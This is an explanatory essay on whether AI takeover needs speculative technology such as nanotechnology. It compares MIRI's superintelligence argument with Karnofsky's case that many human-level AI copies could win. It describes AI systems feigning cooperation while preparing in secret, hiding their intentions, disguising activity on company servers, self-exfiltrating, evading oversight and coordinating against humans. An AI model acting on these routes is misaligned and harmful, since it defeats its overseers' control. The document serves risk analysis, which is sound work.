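# AI takeover without speculative technology, and what it means for estimates of the risk

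## Where the question comes from and what counts as speculative technology

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems seize power over human affairs against people's will, and people cannot take it back. The fear is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each voiced some form of it. In most modern accounts the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, and it takes power because power helps with nearly any goal. The research group Forethought summarizes the worry in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), writing that sufficiently advanced AI might be both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it.

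How an AI system would overpower people has always been the harder part of a takeover to picture, because the system is software on somebody's computers and has no body. For years, the best-known account of how it might act in the physical world relied on molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. Nobody has built such a machine, and some readers stopped taking the argument seriously when it reached that step. Other writers have described takeovers using hacking, money, persuasion, known germs and ordinary robots. People who study the risk disagree about whether those means would be enough, and about how much the answer should change estimates of the danger.

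### Takeover, loss of control and extinction

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish three outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report is a survey of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. It calls loss of control active when the AI itself undermines control, and passive when people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) instead treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

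If a company uses an AI system to manage its data centres, and the system copies itself onto machines abroad where nobody can find every copy, that is an active loss of control. The loss of control is passive if the company and its competitors instead leave more and more to the system until nobody knows how to run the business without it. The escape is not a takeover, because governments, armies and markets still answer to people. It would become one if the copies later gained command of the armies and the banks and no one could dislodge them, even if everyone stayed alive, perhaps in comfort. Extinction is narrower still, since it means the death of every human being. It could also happen without a takeover, for instance through an epidemic that people started themselves.

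These outcomes have different requirements. A runaway program needs little more than computers and a way to pay for them. A takeover requires some way to control people who resist. To kill everyone, an AI would need to reach people on the most remote islands and in the best-stocked bunkers, and if it meant to survive afterward, it would also need power plants and factories that run without human workers. An objection that refutes an extinction scenario may therefore not refute a takeover scenario, and nanotechnology matters most to extinction scenarios.

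### How nanotechnology entered the story

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea of molecular machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and in *Nanosystems* (1992) he calculated what they could do if anyone managed to build them. Their important property was that they could copy themselves. Starting from one machine, forty doublings would produce about a trillion, so a speck of material could in principle become an industry without human workers. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in a public exchange with Drexler in 2003 that such machines could not work as described, and no experiment has settled the question.

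People thinking about AI saw in Drexler's machines a way for an AI to act quickly on the physical world. In a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that an AI would seek "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. It would get there by combining small capabilities, as an intruder combines several weak flaws to gain full control of a computer, and it would try another path if one closed. Nanotechnology was his example of infrastructure fast enough to qualify, though he admitted that he did not know which path a smarter mind would take.

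The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the wider argument its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, summarised the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 8* (2014). Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI bent on control:

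- improving its own intelligence
- strategy
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The takeover then happens in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main source of its own improvement. Next, it prepares in secret while behaving cooperatively. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

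Only one item on Bostrom's list, technology research, is about inventing new tools. People already hack, persuade, plan and make money, though the AI in his account does these things extraordinarily well. The book that brought the subject to a wide audience therefore contained both exotic and ordinary takeover stories. Grace also passed on an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that applies to both. Bostrom reasoned that a modest gain in brainpower gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect, so a large gain in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power.

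The readers' discussion under Grace's summary includes an early disagreement about takeover by ordinary means. One commenter worried about an AI that only traded shares, but did it well enough to amass trillions. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before tolerating that. The reply points to a difference between scenarios with and without speculative technology. Money, hired help and computer networks work through human institutions, which can refuse to cooperate, while a self-copying machine, if one existed, would not need their cooperation.

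Nanotechnology nevertheless stayed the standard illustration. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a widely read list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky described an AI that uses the internet, commercial laboratories and an unwitting helper to obtain a first generation of molecular machinery. That machinery builds more, spreads around the planet, and kills everyone at the same moment. He offered this as a lower bound, because he thought detailed analysis already showed that nanotechnology could do at least enough to kill everyone, and a smarter mind than his might find something better. His more general claim was that a sufficiently powerful mind with a moderately good channel to the outside world would not find it hard to become independent of human infrastructure. If the nanomachines are impossible, that claim could still be true, but the example would give it little support.

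### The search for something more ordinary

People close to MIRI had noticed the difficulty eight years earlier. On 28 April 2014, a few months before Bostrom's book came out, Grace posted a request on MIRI's behalf on LessWrong, a discussion forum Yudkowsky had founded. She recalled the nanotechnology story and asked what else an AI might do if that route were closed. MIRI wanted mechanisms by which an AI on an internet-connected computer could gain control of substantial physical resources. It especially wanted ones that were plausible with technology ordinary scientists would expect within 15 years (by 2029), and so relied little on advanced nanotechnology or quantum computers. The post drew more than a hundred comments.

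The answers were to feed a larger study, which Grace and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, outlined in *Project guide* for any researcher willing to take it on. The study would list concrete ways in which an AI able to outperform people in any intellectual job might gain influence over world affairs. Grace and Muehlhauser thought that if people knew these routes, they could watch them or strengthen security along them, and could judge whether prevention was feasible. They also expected others to take the risk more seriously if they could picture it.

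They also advised checking that no suggestion is hazardous to publish, for example because it is destructive, not obvious, and feasible without a superintelligence. This rule is sensible, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. When a published scenario is vague at a crucial step, the author may have had nothing to put there or may have left it out on purpose, and an outsider usually cannot tell which.

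Grace and Muehlhauser were right about the effect on sceptical readers. A contributor to the same forum complained in a post, *For FAI*, that writers there invoked molecular nanotechnology as though the physics were a detail, which "sets off every crackpot alarm I have". Concrete alternatives also remained scarce. Chin complained in 2025 that the literature still lacked step-by-step accounts of how AI might get from its present abilities to a catastrophe, and drew up simple causal pathways for six kinds of risk to begin filling the gap.

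### A scale for sorting the tools

"Speculative" could describe both a robot that can do a plumber's job and a machine that assembles diamonds atom by atom, since nobody can buy either. A three-step scale separates them. The first step is tools in use today. The second is extensions of today's engineering, which do not exist in the form a scenario needs, though engineers know roughly what to improve. The third is technology that depends on new science, so someone must first make a discovery that may never come. "New technology" here means only the third group, plus anything that would need an engineering breakthrough of similar size.

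| Tool | Place on the scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | In use today | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their attacks |
| Hired labour | In use today | People take paid work online from employers they never meet |
| Known pathogens | In use today | They exist in nature, and laboratories keep and study them |
| General-purpose robots | Extension of today's engineering | AI models that steer robots exist; robots that could replace most manual workers do not |
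| Mirror life | Dependent on new science | Nobody has made an organism from mirror images of life's normal molecules |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Dependent on new science | Nobody has built a machine that assembles things atom by atom and copies itself |

A tool's place near the top of the table means only that nobody has to invent it; the tool may still be hard to use or insufficient for a takeover. AI already has a substantial record in hacking. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. For pathogens, they report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the developers could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. They say it is hard to assess how much material obstacles still hold novices back.

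Some placements are arguable. Chemists can already make certain mirror-image molecules, so mirror life is probably closer to present engineering than nanotechnology is, though a living mirror cell would be much harder to make. "A virus" in a scenario may be a known germ or a newly designed one, and the two should be classified separately. Forethought's list of novel destructive technologies includes bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology. Grouping them is reasonable in a catalogue of dangers, but it doesn't show that some depend much more than others on future discoveries.

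It helps to classify each step of a scenario separately, then judge the whole scenario by the most speculative step it requires. The nanotechnology scenario shows why, and also shows that what counts as speculative changes over time. When Yudkowsky first described it, critics asked how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes into which proteins fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins, and Yudkowsky remarked in *AGI Ruin* that one hears that objection less now. He was right about that step, but predicting the shape of a natural protein is far from designing a working factory out of new ones, which remains as speculative as before. Any such classification therefore needs a date, and the one above is for December 2026.

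### The speculative element that remains

Every takeover scenario assumes an AI more capable than today's, even if the tools it uses are ordinary. The scale sorts tools, not the skill of whoever uses them, so a scenario that uses only hacking and bribery may still assume an AI that does both better than any government. Skill can also affect which tools are available, because an AI good enough at research could make the missing discoveries itself. This is why Bostrom put technology research on his list. Some writers try to keep the assumption about capability modest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, has argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could win if there were very many of them.

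Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They hold that loss of control requires an AI with these abilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The abilities were uneven. Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, failed on longer jobs and lost track of their progress. Models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. In one laboratory study, however, a model copied to new servers the files that researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Bengio and colleagues report that experts are widely split on the likelihood of a future loss of control. Some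 find it implausible, while others think outcomes as bad as extinction are plausible.

That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, some of which is now out of date. At that time, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the length of task they could manage had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, they would have reached about an hour and a half a year later. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The comparison is rough, because "often" is a looser standard than "reliably", but the claim that long autonomous work is out of reach no longer holds for software. AI has also raised the number of flaws people find in some critical software more than tenfold, and safety testers now routinely have to deal with models that recognise tests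 or work around oversight. These developments are not themselves a loss of control, but they weaken one of the main reasons Bengio and colleagues gave for thinking that current systems could not cause one.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, observes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic analyses rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily, by many different paths. If that is right, ruling out nanotechnology removes only one of many paths and changes little. If the paths are few and hard, ruling it out matters more, and it may also change whether an AI would find the attempt worth the risk of failure.

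Removing new technology cannot make a takeover easier, but someone who had assumed that nanotechnology was necessary, and then became convinced that ordinary means would be enough, should raise their estimate of the probability. The effect on timing depends on what the takeover would require. A takeover that had to wait for millions of capable robots would come later than one in which the AI could grow its own factories from a speck of material. A takeover that needed only computers, money and willing helpers would not have to wait for any discovery outside AI.

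## The view that a superintelligence would find a way, whatever the means

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI do not think their case depends on nanotechnology, which they offer as an example of what a much better mind could do. They think a superintelligence would find another way to win if that one failed, just as a grandmaster would still beat a beginner who found a flaw in one particular checkmate.

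Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented this position to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its story of an AI called Sable ends with machines that use up stars and boil the oceans. In the online supplement, under the heading *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they concede that the technologies they name there are all speculative "in a sense". They think it is hard to say which technologies a superintelligence would unlock, but easier to say that its technology would run close to the limits of physics. Another supplement page, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, treats living things as evidence of what those limits allow. A bacterium is a tiny machine that copies itself, which shows that such machinery can exist, but not that anyone could quickly design a better one.

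### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

MIRI's *The problem* (2025), the institute's main short statement of its case, borrows an analogy from Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook. Russell compares the world to a larger chessboard, on which people at some point lose to machines that take in more information and look further ahead than they do.

The analogy is about what an onlooker can predict. To foresee every move that the chess program Stockfish will make, you would have to play as well as Stockfish, but you can foresee the result without knowing much chess at all. Chess ratings even put a number on it. If one player's rating is D points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score (counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half) is

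1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of about 3,550. For a casual player rated 1,100, the formula gives roughly one in 1.3 million.

Yudkowsky uses another comparison to explain why the method might surprise people. If someone sent the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century, craftsmen might manage to build it and still be astonished when cold air came out, because it uses a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody had yet discovered. A superintelligence might likewise use facts about the world that people do not know.

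Chess makes the argument look stronger than it is in some ways. The rating formula works because there are records of millions of chess games, whereas nobody has ever played against a superintelligence. The two sides in chess also start with equal armies. A beginner could beat Stockfish if it had only a king and three pawns, and an AI planning a takeover would start in a world where people own the weapons and the power stations. Finally, Stockfish is programmed with all the rules of chess, so it can calculate exactly what position a move will produce without running an experiment.

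MIRI replies that real life is worse for the weaker side than chess, because it offers many more options. People could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss most of the possible ones. That is a fair point about defence, but the extra options also make it harder for the attacker to predict a plan's effects.

### Many routes, of which only one has to work

MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare and attempt many approaches at once and would need only one to succeed. People would therefore have to block all of them, including those they had never thought of.

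Having many routes helps the AI only if they can fail independently. If ten schemes all need a secret laboratory, good laboratory inspections would stop all ten. A failed attempt may also lead investigators to the others. MIRI's critics think the routes do share an obstacle, since each eventually requires slow and uncertain work in the physical world.

### The argument step by step

The case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

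1. People build an AI far better than they are at science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
2. The AI pursues goals that it could achieve more fully if people were not in control.
3. Ability of this kind converts into power in the physical world, without long experiment and before people can stop it.
4. The AI has many possible routes to that power and needs only one.

Therefore the AI takes over, even though nobody can say how.

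None of the premises mentions nanotechnology. The argument depends mostly on the claim that ability converts into power. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a short restatement of MIRI's case, supports the claim about ability by noting that human brains can do astrophysics although evolution never selected them for it. On this view, a machine with the same general capacity would soon be much better than people at science. But someone can accept this and still doubt that being better at science leads quickly to control of the world.

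Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that superintelligence would be enough for a takeover. In his 2026 essay *2023*, he says he fully believes people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade. He grants, for the sake of argument, that such a machine might want to take over and face no special safeguards. He thinks it would still fail, because intelligence is "neither omniscience nor omnipotence". He also says he would support a ban on AI development if he believed an AI could get from today's knowledge to working nanotechnology overnight.

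### Can thinking replace experiment?

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. That nation would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI expects a superintelligence to beat people for the same reason a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

Developing technology takes tests as well as thought, however, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a project takes people nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for tests. A mind 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about eight hours but still wait a year for the tests, so the whole project would go only about ten times faster. To finish in a month, the AI would also have to cut the waiting by a factor of twelve.

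MIRI thinks a superintelligence could find a way to take over. Software developers test several designs a day because tests are cheap, while designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because a real test is slow and expensive. Every test would seem slow to a very fast mind, so it would plan and simulate every project as carefully as a space probe. It would also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes because these could run experiments and build infrastructure faster.

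This answer has two weaknesses. Engineers can plan a space probe on paper because a great many earlier experiments have taught them the relevant physics extremely well. The preference for tiny machines also makes the argument rely again on technology that was supposed to be only an example. If molecular machinery and new organisms are unavailable, the AI loses one of the main ways MIRI suggests for shortening the wait.

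titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, has pressed the point about simulation hardest. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal investigated the technology in Yudkowsky's lower-bound scenario from *AGI Ruin*, and elsewhere has argued that every plan for world domination will include steps that no computer can calculate. Quantum mechanics gives an equation for how a molecule behaves, but solving it exactly soon becomes hopeless. Benzene, a simple molecule of twelve atoms, has 42 electrons, each with a position in three dimensions. A direct table of their joint state, with only ten points per dimension, would have 10^126 entries. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

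Physicists use approximations instead, often very good ones. But more computing power does not guarantee a more accurate approximation, so they have to build and test anything really new. titotal expects a nanofactory to need extensive trial and error. The takeover would then take longer, the AI could make serious mistakes through bad luck, and people would have more chances to notice.

The usual reply is that a problem can be intractable in general and still be solvable in the cases that matter. Computer scientists proved that even simplified versions of protein folding are intractable in the worst case, but AlphaFold 2 succeeded with most natural proteins, so the mathematics alone doesn't settle the matter. However, AlphaFold avoided the intractable calculation by learning from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about five decades, and nobody has a comparable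 collection for artificial nanomachines.

Critics also like to quote Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. A reader repeats it in a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI. titotal objects that such a webcam cannot detect that masses attract one another, so the data do not contain the answer. Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering the theory as one hypothesis, which is less than Ball attributes to him. A takeover doesn't require inference like this.

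Some things are unpredictable however much anyone knows about them. Ball imagines a dry planet that is about to get rain, and says that no intelligence could work out exactly where its rivers will run in fifty years any faster than nature does. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues for a similar limit using chaos theory, in which tiny uncertainties grow until a forecast is useless. One commenter there answered that a capable AI would come up with plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. This seems right. An engineer who needs water in a particular place can dig a canal without forecasting the river's course over fifty years. Unpredictability still rules out some plans, and it is a bigger problem for plans that depend on how millions of people will react than for plans that can be corrected along the way.

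Ball's last point here concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. Staff at the chipmaker TSMC collectively know how to do things that no single employee could explain, and an AI could not deduce them from first principles. But it might employ or deceive the people who know. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, makes a more general version of this reply to a blogger who doubted that an AI could run its experiments discreetly. Harms asks why it would lack money, friends or access to laboratories. The reply answers the claim that the knowledge is out of reach, but it also means the AI would depend on people for longer.

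### Too many steps

Ball's confidence rests on the combination of obstacles rather than any single one. He argues that a takeover has too many steps that need capital, hidden knowledge or dealings with complex systems, and that too many of these steps run into human oversight.

Harms calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy", a name Yudkowsky coined. Anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a middling probability. People who do this tend to forget that there may be several ways to get through a stage, and that an AI that has passed the early stages has proved more capable than they first assumed. The same method can also make an event look likely. If humanity must survive superintelligence every year for a century, and each year seems 99% safe, the chance of dying is 63%.

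Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger Harms was answering, put the chance that a superintelligence could not defeat humanity at 20%. The blogger suggested that there might be no cheap technology that kills everyone, and that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world through a computer. Harms partly agrees. Intelligence alone did not put people on the moon, which also took ambition, teamwork, capital and labour. But he expects AI to have all of those, and software, unlike von Neumann, can copy itself almost instantly. If nanotechnology and other exotic weapons turn out to be impossible, Harms writes, AIs "could just use robots with guns". They might also win an economic contest, or persuade people to hand over the world.

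Harms is right that counting steps proves little. But his list of alternatives is brief, and each has its own obstacles. For example, someone has to build the robots. He mostly establishes that a takeover does not require a secret invention.

### Weaker systems would come first

titotal's broader objection uses a picture with two bullseyes. One is an AI that does not want to kill or enslave everyone, and the other is an AI that could conquer the planet. Developers are safe if they hit the first before the second. titotal thinks the second is very hard to hit, since all complex software has flaws and companies are unlikely to have removed the ones that matter only for conquering the world. An AI that wanted to take over and was not good enough would try, fail and frighten people. They would then watch AI systems more closely and spend more on safety, so the next attempt would be harder.

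MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its intentions until it can win. titotal answers that waiting is also dangerous for the AI, because a stronger rival with different goals may appear, so some systems would gamble early. Defenders of MIRI's view reply that if one AI does not end the world, people will build a more capable one. titotal accepts this but says defences may improve faster than the attackers, especially if each rogue system faces a thousand equally powerful safe ones. Companies will deliberately train AI in most of the skills a takeover would use, such as planning, hacking and running large organisations, so developers will look for flaws in those areas.

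Much depends on how long it takes AI to go from being able to scare people to being able to beat them. MIRI expects this period to be short, claiming that AI far surpasses people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Go fits that claim, since programs went from losing to weak professionals to beating the best in about a year. Chess does not fit it. A program was playing in amateur tournaments in 1967, but the world champion did not lose a match to a computer until 1997. A few years with AI roughly as good as people at research would give defenders time and much better help from AI.

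### A method that nobody can name

Sceptics complain that an unspecified method cannot be tested. *Contra EY* (2022), posted about a week after *AGI Ruin*, objected that Yudkowsky seemed not very interested in how AI would destroy humanity, and asked whether it could do so without trial and error. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that they do not, and perhaps cannot, settle, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

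One reply is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Climate scientists can say something useful about 2100 although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. But climate scientists can check their models against a century of measurements, and a forecast about superintelligence has no such record. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks it is a mistake to expect a conclusive argument on either side. Sceptics want detailed scenarios, while the people they are asking have good reasons to withhold the details and do not expect to foresee the real method anyway. The sceptics' complaint therefore justifies less confidence in MIRI's conclusion, but does not give much reason to believe the opposite.

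### What the view implies for estimates

For someone who accepts all four premises, ruling out nanotechnology should change the estimated chance of a takeover very little. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively, and that figure includes no separate probability for molecular machines. The estimate from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who is much more optimistic, would also change little. The blogger multiplies the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe, and doubling the 20% chance that a superintelligence could not win lowers the result only to 1.9%.

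The reason for ruling out nanotechnology also matters. A superintelligence may still be able to make other inventions if the obstacle is specific to the chemistry of nanoscale machines. But if nanotechnology is out of reach because every major invention takes years of trial and error, most other inventions will be slow as well, and the premise about converting ability into power loses much of its support.

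Evidence against that premise would weaken the view. Even spectacular success in mathematics or programming bears on the premise only slightly, because neither subject needs a laboratory. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for engineering studies that would test it more directly, such as studies of how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with a large number of AIs that match human abilities and work at human speed, or a hundred times faster. If careful studies kept finding that physical tests limited the speed of progress even with those AIs, MIRI's position would be weaker. Laboratories that already use AI could also measure how many experiments it takes to get a new material or drug to work. On MIRI's view, this number should fall steeply as AI improves. If AI became far better than people at designing experiments and still needed nearly as many of them, that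 would be real evidence against the view.

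## The view that ordinary means and large numbers are enough

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that human-level AI could defeat humanity if there were enough copies and they worked together. By "human-level" he means able to do roughly any task a skilled person could do through a computer, and by "defeat" he means that the AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Karnofsky says the usual story about superintelligence may already convince many readers, but he tries to make his case without it. His argument therefore avoids most of the dispute over how far intelligence can go.

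Karnofsky asks readers to picture a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people should worry about that even if none of those humans are geniuses. His argument requires only that labour can be turned into power, as governments and companies do every day, whereas MIRI's requires that intelligence can be turned into power without long experiment.

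### How many copies there could be

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained it can afterwards run a great many copies at once:

copies that can run for a year = operations used in training ÷ operations one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky adapted his inputs from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, who had estimated the computing needed for AI that could transform the economy. In his footnotes, he assumes 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations per second for running one copy, with the AI arriving around 2036. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so one copy would use about 3.2 × 10^21 operations in a year. The computation used for training could therefore run roughly 320 million copies for a year, which he rounds to 300 million.

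He compares this with more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He treats it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more machines and find ways to run more copies on each machine, which might bring the total into the billions.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. *Counting AGIs* (2024), an essay that collects estimates of this kind, quotes a figure implying that Cotra's median for training was about 10^35 operations. A much lower input is Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 operations for the largest training run it knows of, that of xAI's Grok 4.

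| Inputs | Operations in training | Operations per second for one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 10^30 | 10^14 | about 320 million |
| Karnofsky's training figure, Cotra's central running figure | 10^30 | 10^15 | about 32 million |
| Cotra's central figures | 10^35 | 10^15 | about 3 trillion |
| Grok 4's training, Karnofsky's running figure | 5 × 10^26 | 10^14 | about 160,000 |

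Under this formula, the more computation it takes to train human-level AI, the more copies its makers could run on the first day. This part of the argument is therefore weakest if human-level AI arrives early and takes little computation to train. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020, they would reach 10^30 operations nearly five years after Grok 4. *Counting AGIs* allows for shortages of electric power and projects that they will pass that mark in 2034.

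But AI companies now keep large fleets of machines just for running models, and the formula leaves those out. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's fleet could perform about 10^25 operations a day. Over a year, that is seven times the computing used to train Grok 4.

Epoch AI converted this capacity into a number of workers by counting tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would use about 240,000, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million people. On software tasks, however, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated about 7 million "digital workers", compared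 with 2.1 million staff at the world's largest employer. The 90% range was 400,000 to 300 million.

The same figures can be used to check Karnofsky's guess that the computing needed to run an AI is 10^14 operations per second. They imply that GPT-5 used between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 operations per second when working at a programmer's pace, which puts his guess towards the upper end of the range. By October 2026, Epoch AI had reported that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

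These are counts of workers for the tasks that AI can already do, and GPT-5 could not do most people's whole jobs. Doubling the number of workers also doesn't always double the output. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* concluded that even with millions of virtual researchers, limits on how far they can divide up the work could delay runaway progress.

Readers of Karnofsky's post raised other doubts about the count. One pointed out that a developer who had spent 99% of its budget on training could not afford to run hundreds of millions of copies. Karnofsky replied that backers who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it worked, and that computing keeps getting cheaper. Another reader checked the estimate by comparing the text a model produces with the text it was trained on. Developers in 2022 usually showed a language model each piece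 of text about once, so spending as much on running the model as on training it would produce roughly as much text as it had learned from. That is a lot of text, but by this method the number of copies stops growing when developers run out of new data.

The exact number matters less than it may seem. Seven million skilled workers with a single purpose would be a serious problem for any government, though humans would still far outnumber them. AIs would outnumber humans only after the later growth Karnofsky describes, which requires money, chips and electricity that people currently control.

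### A base that people cannot switch off

Karnofsky grants that people's ability to turn off the servers would make things harder for the AI systems, and most of his appendix is about how they might get around it. He says they would need at least one "AI headquarters", property they control where they can run servers and build equipment without risk of shutdown. He describes two ways the world might look when they try to set one up.

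In one scenario, people deploy AI everywhere because it is profitable. AI systems help run companies and perhaps operate vehicles, robots and military equipment. The hostile ones mostly behave well and wait, much as a population on the edge of revolution avoids isolated attacks that are sure to fail. Most of the computing is in a few places, which people could shut down if the hostile systems' intentions became obvious too soon. So these systems would first try to secure a base by working through human allies who hold property in their own names, disguising what they do on a company's machines, or making a deal with a government. A base that grew strong enough might deter attack, as many small countries do today.

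In the other scenario, people are cautious and give human-level AI only a small share of the world's computing. Karnofsky thinks this could be more dangerous in many ways. He likens it to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", an image he takes from Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher. A single escaped system could copy itself onto machines that no other AI was using, and its numbers could grow quickly.

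When AI is everywhere, people have already done most of the work of a takeover by building the machines and putting AI in charge of them. When AI is scarce, a single system has to break into computers and earn money well enough to grow from almost nothing, and whether AI has those skills is a separate question. The more cautious world also has advantages that Karnofsky mentions only briefly. People there depend less on AI, so they could manage if they had to switch all of it off, and they would more easily notice a sudden rise in the use of computing.

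Karnofsky calls the appendix necessarily speculative and says his concern doesn't depend on any one route to takeover. None of the routes needs molecular nanotechnology. In his scenario, the AI systems could research new weapons, but they could instead make large amounts of military equipment or disable everyone else's computers. The robots he describes extend today's engineering. The largest gap in the scenario is physical work, because AI systems working remotely can't repair a power line and would depend on people until they had enough robots.

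### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then asks who would win. He does not try to prove this premise in the post, but the argument depends on it. Without coordination, the 300 million copies would act as separate employees, and most would be doing their jobs.

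Large numbers of AI systems could end up acting together. Copies of one model have identical weights, so a flaw in one copy's goals is probably present in all of them. Systems from different companies might also turn out alike, because developers train them by similar methods on similar data. Even AI systems with conflicting goals could form an alliance if each expected to gain from it, as people do.

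Many of Karnofsky's readers were unconvinced. Some asked why systems built for different purposes would all oppose human interests in the same way. Others expected AI systems to compete for human helpers, or pointed out that slave revolts have usually failed and that coordination among billions is hard.

One reader raised a deeper objection, that companies will use AI to supervise AI, and whatever helps hostile systems find and trust one another will tend to help the supervisors monitor them too. If the systems conspire by email, a supervisor can read the mailboxes or pose as a fellow conspirator. If they check one another's loyalty by inspecting code, people can inspect it the same way.

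This is a good objection, but it assumes that people look and that they understand what they find. Large numbers also make secrecy harder. If each of 300 million copies had a one in 100 million chance of revealing the plan in a given year, there would be about three leaks a year on average. But identical copies don't fail independently, so there might be no leaks or a great many at once. Most copies also wouldn't have to know about the plan until it began.

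Karnofsky answered that the question was outside the scope of the post, but he thought it reasonably likely that similar training would give AI systems similar goals or make it easier for them to cooperate with one another than with people. He added that he would be extremely nervous if the main reason for feeling safe were that hostile AI systems would fail to team up. This caution is sensible, but it isn't evidence that they would team up.

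His answer to the "balance of power" objection has the same weakness. The objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single group could bring down civilisation. He replies that this helps against one rogue system but not against AI systems that share an interest in displacing people, because then only the total resources on each side count. If the systems do not unite, the objection still holds, and loyal AI would help defend people against the rest. The outcome could also fall in between. In a 2019 exchange with Paul Christiano, Shulman imagined the United States and China falling to their own AI systems while Japan's stayed under human control, leaving a mix of human and machine states.

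Karnofsky expects some warning signs of an attack, but notes that revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly once people see a chance of success. A reader replied that civil wars divide people, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so would have reason to resist together, but admitted that humanity has a patchy record of cooperating against shared threats.

Several readers also doubted that AI would stay at human level for long, since nothing in particular stops progress there. That would make Karnofsky's conclusion easier to reach, but the argument would no longer be separate from MIRI's. *Counting AGIs* lists reasons why progress might pause at about that point:

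- a technical plateau
- government intervention
- a war that cuts off the supply of chips
- restraint by the companies
- the long time it takes to prepare each new training run

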